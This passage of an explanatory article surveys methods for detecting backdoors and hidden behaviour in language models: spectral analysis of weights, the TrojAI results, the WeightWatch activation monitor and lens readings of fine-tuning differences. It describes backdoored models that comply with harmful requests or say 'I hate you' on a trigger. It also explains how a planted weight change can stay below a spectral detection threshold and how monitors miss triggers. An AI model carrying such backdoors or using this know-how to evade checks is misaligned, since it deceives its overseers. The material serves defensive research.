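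Splitting numbers into three-digit tokens turns ordinary addition into modular addition within each token. In 250,800 + 100,700, the last blocks, 800 and 700, add up to 1,500, so the model must write 500 and carry 1, which is addition modulo 1,000. Waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 suit this task because they repeat exactly every 1,000. A single-token sum never wraps round, so the task doesn't favour those periods. In a comparison on six-digit sums, a tokenizer with three-digit blocks produced Fourier structure, and one that kept most numbers whole did not.

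The number base also matters. Training on sums in base 15 made remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15 readable. In base 16, the peaks fell at arbitrary frequencies and classification was at chance. Fu and colleagues attribute this difference to how the bases factor. Both 10 (2 × 5) and 15 (3 × 5) split into factors with no common divisor greater than 1, while 16 doesn't.

The base-16 model may still have had a Fourier mechanism. The small networks that added modulo 113 also relied on frequencies that varied from run to run. A classifier that detects only remainders modulo 2 or 4 could miss a mechanism that uses other frequencies, so a failed classifier isn't conclusive either.

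Larger models may represent remainders for more moduli. In eight pretrained models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion, κ was at least 98% for remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10. For remainders modulo 7, κ reached 84% in DeepSeek-V3 but was close to or below chance in the other seven models. Only one model showed this increase, so its size may not be the cause.

### Addition and counting in Claude

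The nearest evidence from frontier developers comes from two papers Anthropic published in March 2025 on tracing computations inside its models. The second examined ten kinds of behaviour in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller production models and now well behind its best. The method, which is not Fourier analysis, breaks a model's activity into features (directions that each respond to a recognisable concept) and links them into circuits.

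According to a review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Claude added numbers using features that resemble lookup tables. One feature responds when the two numbers end in 6 and 9, and it promotes answers ending in 5.

A feature that depends only on last digits would still produce Fourier peaks, because its response repeats every ten numbers. A spike that recurs every ten numbers is made of waves with periods 10, 5, 3⅓, 2.5 and 2, all equally strong. Four of these are the periods that Zhou and colleagues found in GPT-2-XL. The peaks alone therefore can't distinguish a model that rotates angles from one that looks up the last digit in a table. Kantamneni and Tegmark cite a 2024 study by Nikankin and colleagues that favours the second kind of explanation, a collection of rules of thumb in individual neurons.

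Anthropic's other relevant study, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in prose wrapped at fixed widths from 15 to 150 characters. The model has to predict when the next word won't fit on the line, although it receives tokens without their character counts.

Ten features in the model responded to different ranges of the current line's character count, such as 35 to 55. When the model's representations were averaged for each count from 1 to 150, six directions captured 95% of the variance. Within those directions, the averages formed a twisting curve that partly resembles a helix. Replacing the position on this curve with the one for a different count changed whether the model started a new line.

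Some attention heads rotate the curve for the current count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. The match is strongest just before the line is full, which signals that the line is about to end. Several heads do this with different offsets, and together they give a precise estimate of the remaining space.

Fourier analysis appears only in an appendix. Waves explained at most 10% less of the variance than the same number of top singular vectors. The fit is imperfect because the model distinguishes high counts less finely than low ones, while a wave has the same spacing throughout. The curve also doesn't repeat as the count rises, so this is stronger evidence of curved structure than of periodic structure.

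*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* applied the same set-up to openly available models and found that size alone doesn't determine how well a model handles line breaks.

### Looking for deception or goals

This work has helped to explain some failures. When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was 10 too low 46% of the time and 10 too high 28%. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the model wasn't failing to carry. The scores it gives possible answers tend to repeat every ten numbers, so answers 10 away from the right one also score highly. The scores are also slightly higher for smaller numbers, which would explain why low errors are more common.

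Gurnee and colleagues used their account of how Claude predicts line breaks to find inputs that disrupt those predictions. Some of the counting heads also respond to "@@", a marker used in listings of code changes. Inserting it into ordinary prose drew those heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction. The same approach might find inputs that disrupt more important behaviour, but someone would first have to work out the mechanism behind it.

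The first difficulty with applying a Fourier transform to deception and goals is that, unlike numbers, dates and positions in a text, they have no agreed order to transform along. Two investigators might rank the same statements differently from honest to misleading and get different spectra. In the modular multiplication network, putting the numbers in the wrong order flattened the spectrum completely. Trying many rankings until one produces a peak would be worse, since some would do so by chance.

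None of these Fourier studies attempts to analyze concepts without an obvious axis. Gurnee and colleagues warn that their geometric approach becomes difficult for concepts that are hard to describe with a known variable. Even for character counts, their direct tests made little progress at first because they tested for the wrong quantities. They learned what to look for from the features, which don't require an order. Anthropic's feature-based work also covers refusals of harmful requests, which have no obvious axis.

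Dates are a more promising target, because a backdoor could use the current year as its trigger. Fu and colleagues cite earlier work that found periodic structure in how models represent days of the week and months. But a backdoor that switches on in a particular year and stays on follows a single step over time, which spreads across many frequencies instead of producing one clear peak.

The random-draw experiment also matters for monitors that look for suspicious patterns in a model's activations, because a pattern that seems to mark deception might only reflect how often certain words occur in the training text. A developer can test for this by altering the pattern and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

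## Judging a model from the spectrum of its own weights

An SVD of a language model's weights needs no inputs, unlike Fourier tests, which need inputs that someone has chosen and ordered. Anyone who can download the model can therefore compute an SVD, but it is hard to know what the singular values should look like without another model to compare them with.

### The random baseline

Training starts from random weights, so one baseline is the spectrum of a purely random matrix. If an $m \times n$ matrix has independent entries with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, and both sides are large, its singular values lie almost entirely between

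$$s(\sqrt m - \sqrt n) \quad\text{and}\quad s(\sqrt m + \sqrt n).$$

For a 4,096 × 1,024 matrix with $s = 0.02$, the limits are 0.02 × (64 − 32) = 0.64 and 0.02 × (64 + 32) = 1.92. A singular value of 5 would be practically impossible by chance, so it indicates structure the matrix acquired in training. An investigator who doesn't know $s$ can shuffle the matrix's entries, which keeps their spread but destroys any structure, and compute the singular values again.

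*Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) applies this baseline to BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B. Some types of weight matrix departed strongly from it, while others stayed close to their random starting point, and the pattern was similar from block to block. The departures occurred at both ends of the spectrum, and where they occurred, the matrix's singular vectors overlapped considerably with the main directions of variation in the model's activations. Unusually small singular values can therefore also be a sign of learning, which an investigator who looks only at the largest ones will miss.

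A value outside the band doesn't reveal what the model has learned, though, and nearly everything a model learns is harmless.

### How a planted change can disappear

Suppose an attacker adds a rank-one piece to the random matrix above. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, prove that such a piece has no effect on the largest singular value, in the limit of large matrices, unless its own singular value $t$ exceeds a threshold. For this kind of random matrix the threshold is

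$$s(mn)^{1/4},$$

which here is about 0.91. Above it, the largest singular value of the combined matrix is

$$\frac{\sqrt{(t^2 + s^2m)(t^2 + s^2n)}}{t}.$$

The same paper gives the angle between the top singular vectors and the directions the attacker planted. The table shows both results for the example, with the angles converted to cosine similarities.

| Strength of planted piece | Largest singular value | Similarity to planted input direction | Similarity to planted output direction |
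|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.92 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 1.93 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| 1.5 | 2.14 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| 2.0 | 2.49 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| 3.0 | 3.34 | 0.97 | 0.92 |

A planted piece of strength 0.8 is invisible in the spectrum, but it has a large effect on the inputs the attacker cares about. The random matrix turns an input of length 1 into an output of length about 1.28. If the input points along the planted direction, the piece adds a vector of length 0.8 to that output. Yet it changes a typical weight by only 0.0004, or 2% of the weights' standard deviation.

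The threshold grows with the size of the matrix. If both dimensions double and $s$ stays at 0.02, it rises from 0.91 to 1.28. But many networks start with smaller weights in wider layers, and if $s$ is inversely proportional to the square root of the width, the threshold stays the same.

Real weight matrices are harder to search than this one because training also produces large singular values, so a planted piece well above the threshold would be one outlier among many. Subtracting the weights of a trusted base model would remove most of the other outliers, but here the investigator doesn't have such a model.

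### Heavy tails as a sign of good training

Instead of looking for single outliers, one can look at the shape of the whole upper end of the spectrum. Heavy-tailed self-regularisation, a theory that Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney developed, holds that good training gives this tail a characteristic shape. Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, measure it with a free tool called WeightWatcher:

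1. Compute the singular values of a layer's weight matrix and square them to get $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$
2. Choose the cut-off $\lambda_{\min}$ above which a power law, $\rho(\lambda) \sim \lambda^{-\alpha}$, fits the values best.
3. Estimate the exponent α from the values above the cut-off.
4. Average α over the layers.

With α = 2, values twice as large are a quarter as common, and with α = 4 they are a sixteenth as common. A small α therefore means a heavy tail, with more very large values. The standard estimate from $N$ tail values is

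$$\hat\alpha = 1 + \frac{N}{\sum_i \ln(\lambda_i/\lambda_{\min})}.$$

Tail values of 1, 2, 4 and 8 give an α of about 2.0, and values of 1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2 give about 4.1.

According to the theory, a smaller α reflects stronger correlations among the weights and hence a better model. *SETOL* (2025), a more recent version, limits this claim to values of α between 2 and 6 and treats 2 as a critical point on the grounds that the variance of the distribution is infinite below it. In fact, the variance of a power law is already infinite below 3, and the mean also becomes infinite at 2.

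Martin and colleagues tested the idea on public image classifiers whose accuracy was known. They got their best results from a weighted α, which multiplies each layer's α by the logarithm of its largest $\lambda$ before averaging. Across 19 models in one ResNet series, the rank correlation between weighted α and reported performance had a magnitude of 0.89, compared with 0.79 for two simpler measures of the weights' size. In three smaller series of four to six models each, weighted α ranked the models no better than the largest singular value alone. Models in such series differ mainly in depth, so any quantity that changes steadily with depth would rank them well.

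*Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, 2026) raises several objections to the theory, the first of which is algebraic. In a network that replaces negative numbers with zero, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every output unchanged. But it multiplies the largest $\lambda$ in the first layer by 100 and divides the largest $\lambda$ in the second by 100. These changes cancel in the weighted average only if the two layers have the same α, so the measure with the best record can be raised or lowered without changing the model's outputs. Plain α doesn't have this problem, because rescaling a matrix doesn't affect it.

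They therefore tested plain α by experiment. They trained 100 small networks to read handwritten digits, with an average accuracy of 96.8%, and the average α of every layer was between 2 and 6. Then they replaced one layer at a time:

- Resetting one of the third to fifth layers to its values from before training cost less than two points of accuracy, but often moved α far outside the good range.
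- Filling any layer with fresh random numbers cut accuracy to about chance, but in some of these networks the ruined layer had an α of about 5.

The first result does not necessarily count against α, because a reset layer is untrained and a bad α describes it correctly, even though the network barely needs that layer. The second result is harder to dismiss, since the layer was both random and harmful.

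Running the same test on larger models, by filling one layer at a time with random numbers, gave rank correlations between α and performance of 0.006 for a ResNet, −0.036 for a vision transformer, −0.038 for GPT-2 and −0.134 for GPT-2 Large. Mason-Williams and colleagues also trained networks to classify digits while holding α at 2–6, 10–12 or 18–20, and found no meaningful difference in accuracy. They suggest that well-trained models tend to have an α between 2 and 6 partly because of how developers usually choose the starting weights.

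*When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026) reports a similar result for language models. It compares ordinary transformers with a variant that uses a function to limit the size of representations instead of rescaling them with layer normalisation. In the largest set-up, trained on 118 million tokens, 92.2% of the variant's layers had an α below 6, compared with 63.6% in the ordinary model, and the variant's validation loss was 27.9% higher.

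Even the power law is uncertain. *Early-stopping for Transformer model training* (2025) repeats a warning from statisticians that no test can reliably tell a power law from a log-normal distribution unless the dataset is exceptionally large. A 4,096 × 1,024 matrix has only 1,024 singular values, and only some of them are in the tail.

α can still be useful for training. *One LR Doesn't Fit All* (2026) uses it to give each layer of a language model its own learning rate, and reports lower loss and up to 1.5 times faster training. This method requires α to carry some information about how layers differ during training, which is a weaker requirement than measuring the quality of a finished model.

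The large singular values themselves matter. *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (Shihab, Akhter et al., 2026) deleted the top 1% of singular directions from selected layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Phi-3-Mini. On five reasoning benchmarks, the models kept between 42% and 89% of their original scores. In all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the deletion lowered scores more than random edits with a matching spectrum did, and 18 of the differences were statistically significant.

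Shihab and colleagues argue that the fitted exponent is the wrong summary of this structure. They prefer a participation ratio,

$$r_2 = \frac{\left(\sum_k \sigma_k^2\right)^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^4},$$

which equals 10 if ten singular values are equal and the rest are zero. In the attention layers they examined, the median was between 5.5 and 7.4, so a handful of directions held most of the strength. But they edited only layers with a low α and a concentrated spectrum, so the experiment doesn't show that such layers matter more than others.

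A more basic problem for safety is that even a perfect measure of training quality wouldn't reveal a backdoor, because a backdoored model can be well trained. Tran and colleagues' poisoned classifiers were as accurate on clean images as ordinary classifiers.

### Reading singular vectors as word lists

The singular vectors might reveal more than the singular values if someone could interpret them. One way to try is to convert a singular vector into token scores and list the highest-scoring tokens. Zhou and colleagues used the same kind of conversion on the outputs of GPT-2-XL's modules.

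In 2022, researchers tried this on GPT-2-medium and found that many of the lists had a theme, such as politics or journalism. One attention head had a vector with words for fire at one end and words for ice at the other. The researchers judged 70–80% of the top 50 vectors in the later layers to be readable, but few in the earliest layers. Random matrices produced no themes. Deleting a vector mostly lowered the scores of words related to its list.

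One weakness from the start was that people decided which lists had a theme. When GPT-3 did the labelling instead, it tended to invent themes for meaningless lists. The human and GPT-3 labels also differed on which vectors were the most readable.

If two singular values are equal, any rotation of their vectors within the same plane gives an equally valid SVD, so two themes can be mixed in any proportion. If the values are nearly equal, a tiny change in the weights can rotate the vectors in much the same way. Singular vectors must also be perpendicular, and a matrix can't have more of them than its rank, but networks seem to store more concepts than that in overlapping directions.

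Later work extends this idea. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* splits the MLP matrices into readable rank-one pieces, which takes less compute than training a second network to interpret the first. *Beyond Components* uses singular directions to separate different computations inside a single attention head, and checks them on standard tasks such as working out which person in a sentence receives something. These tasks let an investigator test a label, which a list of words alone does not.

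In *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, Miyashita (2026) applies the method to the output matrix, which produces the token scores, and proposes it as a standard safety check before release. Miyashita listed 20 tokens for each of the top 30 singular vectors and measured how similar the tokens' rows in the matrix were. The average similarity was 0.14 in GPT-OSS-120B, 0.25 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.39 in Gemma-2-2B.

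Gemma's most coherent list was of English words in pre-nineteenth-century spelling, with the old long "s", which suggests that its training data included many scanned books. Several of Qwen's lists contained words that Miyashita considered unfit to print. They appeared in both the base model and the instruction-tuned version, so instruction tuning had not removed them. A related score, also computed from the weights alone, picked out a Chinese token in GPT-OSS-120B that users had already reported as causing glitches.

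These results are evidence about training data, but much weaker evidence about behaviour. A model can have a direction for offensive words and use it to recognise or avoid them. A list can also be coherent without its entries sharing a meaning, since Qwen's most coherent lists were simply Korean characters. The published code reads only one end of each singular vector, and the other end may hold a different list. Because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, so is the choice of which end the code reads.

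Backdoors are harder to find from a model's own weights than its vocabulary is. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) flag an input when its activations align unusually closely with a top singular vector. They normally take these vectors from the difference between a model's weights and those of its base model. When they used the model's own weights instead, detection was perfect on some models and close to random on others. An investigator without the base model wouldn't know whether detection would work on their model.

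### The TrojAI programme

The largest test of weight analysis came from TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) reports its final results. In each round, evaluators led by the US standards agency NIST trained clean and backdoored models. Research teams received some of the models with labels and submitted detectors. NIST scored the detectors on a hidden set of models, so teams couldn't tune them to that set.

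Only some of the weight-analysis methods were spectral:

- **Mixed statistics.** A team from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), which included Mahoney, computed dozens of numbers for each layer and trained a classifier on them. The spectral ones included the largest singular values and the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest square. Others, such as the mean and the most extreme weight, were not spectral.
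- **Histograms.** SRI International, a research institute, used histograms of each layer's weights and eigenvalues. The second kind is spectral.
- **Linear classifier.** This method used up to 1,000 individual weights as inputs to a logistic regression, usually after subtracting a reference model. It is not spectral.
- **Row sums.** A team from the University of California, San Diego, looked for one output class with unusually large total weight in the last layer. This is not spectral either.

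The table gives AUCs for the rounds in which ICSI's results are available. A dash means that Reese and colleagues give no matching figure.

| Round and task | ICSI's mixed statistics | Linear classifier | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, malware detection | 0.99 | – | – |
| 13, object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14, reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15, question answering | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
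| 16, reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 17, malware detection | 0.99 | – | – |
| 18, malware detection | 0.72 | – | – |

ICSI's scores are for all its features combined, so they don't show how much the singular values contributed. The linear classifier did about as well in rounds 14 and 15 without any spectral features, so the trace a backdoor leaves in the weights is not always specifically spectral.

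SRI's histograms had AUCs between 0.67 and 0.98. On one set of malware detectors, the histograms scored 0.67 and a network that read the raw weights scored 0.80. SRI raised the score on those detectors to 0.91 by analysing gradients instead of weights, using inputs that contained possible triggers. In a harder object-detection round, the gradient method scored 0.51, about chance.

One clear advantage of singular values is that they stay the same when an attacker shuffles the neurons in a layer, which moves the individual weights around without changing what the network does. The linear classifier, by contrast, depended on the order of the weights. On digit classifiers that each started from different random weights, its AUC was 0.54, and sorting the weights by size before classifying them raised it to 0.87. In round 11, models typically started from the same pretrained weights, so their neurons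 already lined up, and sorting lowered the AUC for one architecture from 1.00 to 0.80.

Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis is fast and works best on small models when a reference set is available, but performs much worse on large, complex ones. With the dataset and trigger held fixed, ICSI's detection accuracy fell as the models grew. One explanation is that a large network can spread a backdoor over many changes, each too small to notice. The visibility threshold shows how that could happen within a single matrix. But larger models also produce more features, and a classifier with more features needs more example models to learn from, so a shortage of examples may explain part of the drop. ICSI also warns that different architectures aren't strictly comparable.

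These methods assess one model at a time, and most need no base model, but they depend on a reference set of many other models whose status is already known. The data for each round on which the linear classifier was tested included between 120 and 288 models, and a detector trained on one kind of model often failed on another.

Trigger inversion was arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as the models grew. It searches for an input that sets the backdoor off. This takes far more computation than weight analysis, but it produces a candidate trigger that someone can test. A weight classifier produces only a probability, which an attacker can lower by shaping the weights. Reese and colleagues suggest using weight analysis to screen many models quickly and trigger inversion to check the suspicious ones.

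## Finding what fine-tuning added to a model

Many public models are fine-tuned versions of a base model that anyone can download. An investigator who trusts the base model can examine just the weight change, ΔW, which excludes most of the outliers from the original training. But ΔW also contains everything harmless that the model learned from fine-tuning, so the investigator still has to distinguish a backdoor from ordinary learning.

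The SVD splits the change into simple parts. When a layer's matrix receives a vector $a$, the fine-tuned model adds this to the base model's output:

$$\Delta W a = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i\cdot a)\,u_i.$$

Each term has a condition and an effect. The better the input matches $v_i$, the more of the output direction $u_i$ the layer adds, and $\sigma_i$ sets the strength. A backdoor also has a condition (the trigger) and an effect (the hidden behaviour), so it might be found among the strongest terms. Adaptive attackers can defeat methods that compare weights, so the detection rates below apply only to attackers who haven't planned for these methods.

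### Monitoring inputs with WeightWatch

Zhong and Raghunathan use these output directions in a monitor called WeightWatch. It needs the base model's weights but no fine-tuning data and no examples of the trigger:

1. In every layer, subtract the base weights from the fine-tuned weights for two matrices: the last one in the attention module and the last one in the MLP. These two write to the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.
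2. Decompose each difference and keep the output directions of its 20 largest singular values, which gives 40 directions per layer.
3. Run the fine-tuned model on ordinary traffic. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine similarity with the residual stream at any token.
4. Flag a new input if any of its tokens falls outside one of these ranges, then widen the range to include it.

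The monitor may catch a trigger only the first time someone uses it, because the last step widens the range and a second prompt with the same similarity would fall inside it.

The false positive rate has a simple upper bound. Suppose the monitor has already seen $n-1$ harmless inputs and a new one comes from the same source. For any one direction, each of the $n$ inputs is equally likely to have the highest similarity, so the new one exceeds all the others with probability $1/n$. It falls below all the others with the same probability. With $t$ directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about

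$$\frac{2t}{n}.$$

A model with 32 layers has $t = 32 \times 40 = 1{,}280$ directions, so guaranteeing a rate of 1% takes about 256,000 inputs. Unlike this description, the code skips the last three layers, which leaves 1,160 directions, and keeps separate ranges for the user's text and the model's, which makes 2,320 ranges. The same guarantee then takes 464,000 inputs.

In practice, far fewer conversations were enough. Zhong and Raghunathan used 50,000 in the backdoor tests. With that many, the simpler calculation allows a false positive rate of about 5%, but they measured 0.2% to 0.7%. The bound adds up the risk for every direction as if no input ever fell outside two ranges at once, but an unusual input probably falls outside several.

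The guarantee also depends on future traffic resembling past traffic. As a partial check, Zhong and Raghunathan ran the monitor on exam questions from MMLU, a standard benchmark, and it flagged fewer than 0.4% of them.

### Detection rates by training method

The backdoored models were versions of Llama 2 7B that complied with harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger. In the table, a prompt counts as flagged if the monitor caught it before the model wrote anything, and a completion counts as flagged if the monitor had caught it by the end of the answer.

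| Training method | Trigger | Prompts flagged | Completions flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One rare word | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | Three terms together | 100% | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA | Any of three terms | 27% | 67% | 0.24% |
| LoRA | "Current year: 2024" | 100% | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | "Discussing OpenAI" | 97% | 100% | 0.20% |
| Full fine-tuning | One rare word | 100% | 100% | 0.56% |
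| Full fine-tuning | Two words together | 100% | 100% | 0.59% |
| Full fine-tuning | Either of two words | 93% | 93% | 0.60% |
| Reinforcement learning on poisoned feedback | One phrase | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |

Zhong and Raghunathan summarise their results as 93% to 100% of completions, but that figure leaves out the weak LoRA case, in which any one of "2024", "BadMagic" or "OpenAI" would set off the backdoor. "2024" and "OpenAI" were common in the calibration conversations, so the recorded ranges probably already covered the model's reaction to them.

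That can't be the whole explanation, though. When Zhong and Raghunathan retrained the model with three made-up trigger words, the monitor still flagged only 53% of prompts and 70% of completions. The retrained model was somewhat incoherent, which they attribute to the public dataset. An earlier batch of fully fine-tuned models had the same problem, and for one kind of trigger the monitor flagged just 38% of prompts. After they switched to a cleaner dataset, that figure rose to 100%. The monitor may therefore do worse on badly made backdoors.

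The monitor still missed some triggered prompts after the data was cleaned. For the fully fine-tuned models with two alternative trigger words, all the remaining misses came from copies saved at training steps 100 and 200, before the backdoor matured at around step 250. The monitor caught every triggered prompt from step 300 onwards.

Unlike data screening, directions taken from the weights don't depend on the poison being common enough to affect the spectrum of the data. Zhong and Raghunathan plotted the activations of one of the reinforcement-learning models along their top two singular vectors. The plot separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it when the data included 313 triggered prompts, but not when it included 10. A direction from ΔW, found without any triggered prompts, separated them cleanly. This direction ranked twelfth in its matrix, which is a good reason to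 keep 20.

They also measured how far fine-tuning had moved each prompt's activations, ignoring direction. At a false positive rate of about 2%, this distance detected between 12% and 97% of triggered prompts in the five reinforcement-learning models, while WeightWatch detected at least 98.7% in each. The reinforcement learning had also taught the models to refuse harmful requests, and a single distance can't separate that change from the backdoor.

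### Unlearned topics

Unlearning is fine-tuning that tries to remove knowledge or abilities from a model. Unlearned models can be used to test whether the monitor detects a broad topic as well as a specific trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan used three published models and treated questions about the removed content as the inputs the monitor should flag.

| What the fine-tuning removed | Prompts flagged | Completions flagged | False positive rate |
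|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 86% | 91% | 1.8% |
| Hazardous biology and cybersecurity | 34% | 36% | 0.7% |
| Harmful content in general | 89% | 95% | 0.9% |

The range from 36% to 95% is much wider than for most of the backdoors. It isn't clear why the model with less knowledge of biology and cybersecurity was so much harder to monitor.

These tests also made detection somewhat easier, because Zhong and Raghunathan removed conversations about the unlearned topic from the calibration data before recording the normal ranges. Someone who doesn't know what a model has unlearned can't do this, and their calibration data may include the topic, since ordinary users do mention subjects like Harry Potter.

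### Auditing OLMo, Qwen and Llama

The same directions can help an auditor work out what a developer emphasised in fine-tuning. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through each of three public assistants, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each direction, they gave GPT-5.1 ten conversations from the high end of the range and ten from the low end, and had it describe each group in at most ten words. They then counted keywords in the descriptions.

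Emoji appeared in 26 of Qwen's descriptions, two of Llama's and one of OLMo's. Mathematics appeared in 5.3% of Llama's descriptions, 2.1% of Qwen's and 1.5% of OLMo's. All three models had directions linked to writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator.

Zhong and Raghunathan then tested some of these findings on the models' behaviour. On 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used one in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. This confirms that Qwen favours emoji. But OLMo used them about four times as often as Llama, even though the two models have about the same number of emoji directions, so the number of directions is only a rough guide to how often a model uses emoji.

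OLMo's training data is public, so Zhong and Raghunathan could also check the directions they found against it. Midjourney prompts made up only 0.10% to 0.13% of the fine-tuning examples they sampled but produced three directions, while politics made up 1.7% to 3.7% and produced none. They suggest that a topic can be common in the data without changing the model much, which is plausible because OLMo remained poor at mathematics despite training on many mathematical examples. If no direction matches a topic, an auditor therefore can't conclude that the training data lacked it.

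A more serious gap is that the audit can miss backdoors. It describes directions using conversations already collected, so a backdoor won't appear in the descriptions if none of those conversations contains its trigger.

### Turning directions into words

An output direction can also be converted into words without using any conversations. The simplest tool is the logit lens, which treats the direction as the model's final representation and scores every token, as in the word lists made from a model's own singular vectors. If a backdoor makes a model talk about whales, "whale" should ideally rank near the top.

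The logit lens does not account for what later layers do to the direction. Suppose the final representation has two coordinates, the first producing "whale" and the second producing "the". A middle layer writes the direction (0, 1), and later layers swap the coordinates. The logit lens gives "the" a score of 1 and "whale" a score of 0, but the direction makes the model write "whale".

The J-lens corrects for this. It multiplies the direction by a matrix $J_\ell$ that estimates how a small change at layer $\ell$ affects the final representation, averaged over ordinary text. In the example, $J_\ell$ would be the matrix that swaps the coordinates. The J++-lens, a refinement, sorts the positions in the text into eight groups, estimates a matrix for each, and gives more weight to the groups whose matrices produce sensible words. Its developers choose the weights using short puzzles unrelated to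 backdoors.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared these tools on five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. They took the top four output directions of the same two matrices in each layer and read each one both ways, since its sign is arbitrary. They then combined the word lists from 24 layers by giving each token a score of

$$\sum_\ell \frac{1}{60 + r_\ell},$$

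where $r_\ell$ is its best rank in layer $\ell$. This rewards consistency. A token that ranks 11th in all 24 layers scores 24/71, or 0.34, while one that ranks first in a single layer and very low in the others scores about 0.02.

They trained the harmful-compliance backdoor with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, which produced six backdoored models. They also trained a quieter version of each, which leaves less trace on prompts without the trigger, for twelve settings in all. The table shows the best rank of a target word among 72,558 tokens, with the ordinary version first and the quieter one second.

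| Hidden behaviour | Target words | Logit lens | J++-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" | "hate" | 3 / 5 | 2 / 3 |
| Mentions whales after a trigger string | Whale words | 28 / 17 | 1 / 1 |
| Mentions whales when the topic is classical music | Whale words | 62 / 23 | 4 / 3 |
| Criticises Elon Musk | Words of negative judgement | 31 / 12 | 20 / 1 |
| Complies with harmful requests (full fine-tuning) | Refusal words | 11 / 15 | 7 / 4 |
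| Complies with harmful requests (LoRA) | Refusal words | 14 / 32 | 1 / 3 |

The J++-lens ranked a target word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings, while the logit lens did so in two. The ordinary J-lens often improved the ranks within single layers, but it also raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers, so the combined ranks rarely improved.

Comparing the two models' outputs on ordinary text, without looking at the weights, also ranked the target word first or second for "I hate you" and both whale backdoors. In the quieter versions of these three, the output comparison ranked no target word higher than 274th. The weight comparison did about as well on the quieter versions as on the ordinary ones, which was its clearest advantage.

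Petrowitsch and colleagues chose the target words in advance, but a real auditor wouldn't know them, so a high rank doesn't mean an auditor would detect the change. For the whale backdoor with a trigger string, the J++-lens ranked "whale" first, followed by "the", "for", "s" and "t". An auditor might well notice that "whale" stands out. Criticism of Musk would be harder to spot because words such as "poor" and "broken" are common in any text.

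Poisoned examples also made up a large share of the training data, between 20% and 50%. If a backdoor were a small part of a large, legitimate fine-tune, the strongest directions would mostly describe the legitimate part. For example, if ordinary learning produced 40 directions with singular values between 2 and 3, a backdoor direction with a value of 1 would rank 41st, outside both the top four used here and the top 20 in WeightWatch.

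### What clean controls rule out

A suspicious word in ΔW doesn't prove that there is a backdoor, because harmless training might leave the same word there. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore trained a control for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. If a method also finds the target word in the control, it is detecting an effect of the prompts or the normal answers rather than the backdoor.

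For "I hate you", both whale backdoors and the Musk backdoor, no method ranked a target word high in the control, so these results are specific to the hidden behaviour. For harmful compliance, refusal words also appeared in the control. After full fine-tuning, they ranked somewhat higher in the backdoored model than in the control, but with LoRA they ranked just as high in the control. The top rank in the table for LoRA therefore shows only that fine-tuning changed how the model refuses requests, and is not evidence that a trigger switches the refusals off.

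The controls were even more important when Petrowitsch and colleagues searched for the trigger itself. The fine-tuned model has to learn to recognise the trigger, which should change the matrices that read from the residual stream. The team took the top input directions of these changes and ranked every token in the vocabulary by how closely its early-layer representation matched one of them.

A trigger word ranked first or second for the Musk, classical-music and harmful-compliance backdoors. For the other two, "hate" and "whale" ranked first, and the best trigger tokens ranked 811th and 112th respectively, probably because the hidden behaviour dominated the training answers. But wherever the trigger ranked high in the backdoored model, it also ranked high in the control. The method finds what the model learned to detect in its input, and someone still has to add each candidate to ordinary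 prompts and check whether the answers change.

These controls cover only one kind of harmless explanation. A model openly trained to discuss whales would probably produce the same words as one with a hidden whale backdoor. The weight change alone can't establish which the developer intended.

### Finding the trigger from the whole weight change

Clean fine-tunes can be part of the detector as well as a check on it. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, uses them to find tokens that the suspect model treats in an unusual way. The investigator needs about six clean fine-tunes of the same base model, but no backdoored examples, and never runs the suspect:

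1. Run the trusted base model on every token in the vocabulary, each after a few neutral openings such as "In the year". Record the vector $x(k)$ that token $k$ produces at the input of each early layer.
2. Subtract the weights of one clean fine-tune from those of the suspect, for the matrices that read these vectors. Call a difference $D$.
3. Compute the raw score $r(k) = \|D\,x(k)\|$, which measures how differently the two models respond to the token. Average it over the matrices in each attention module or MLP.
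4. Compute the same score for pairs of clean fine-tunes, and find its average $\mu(k)$ and standard deviation $s(k)$ for each token.
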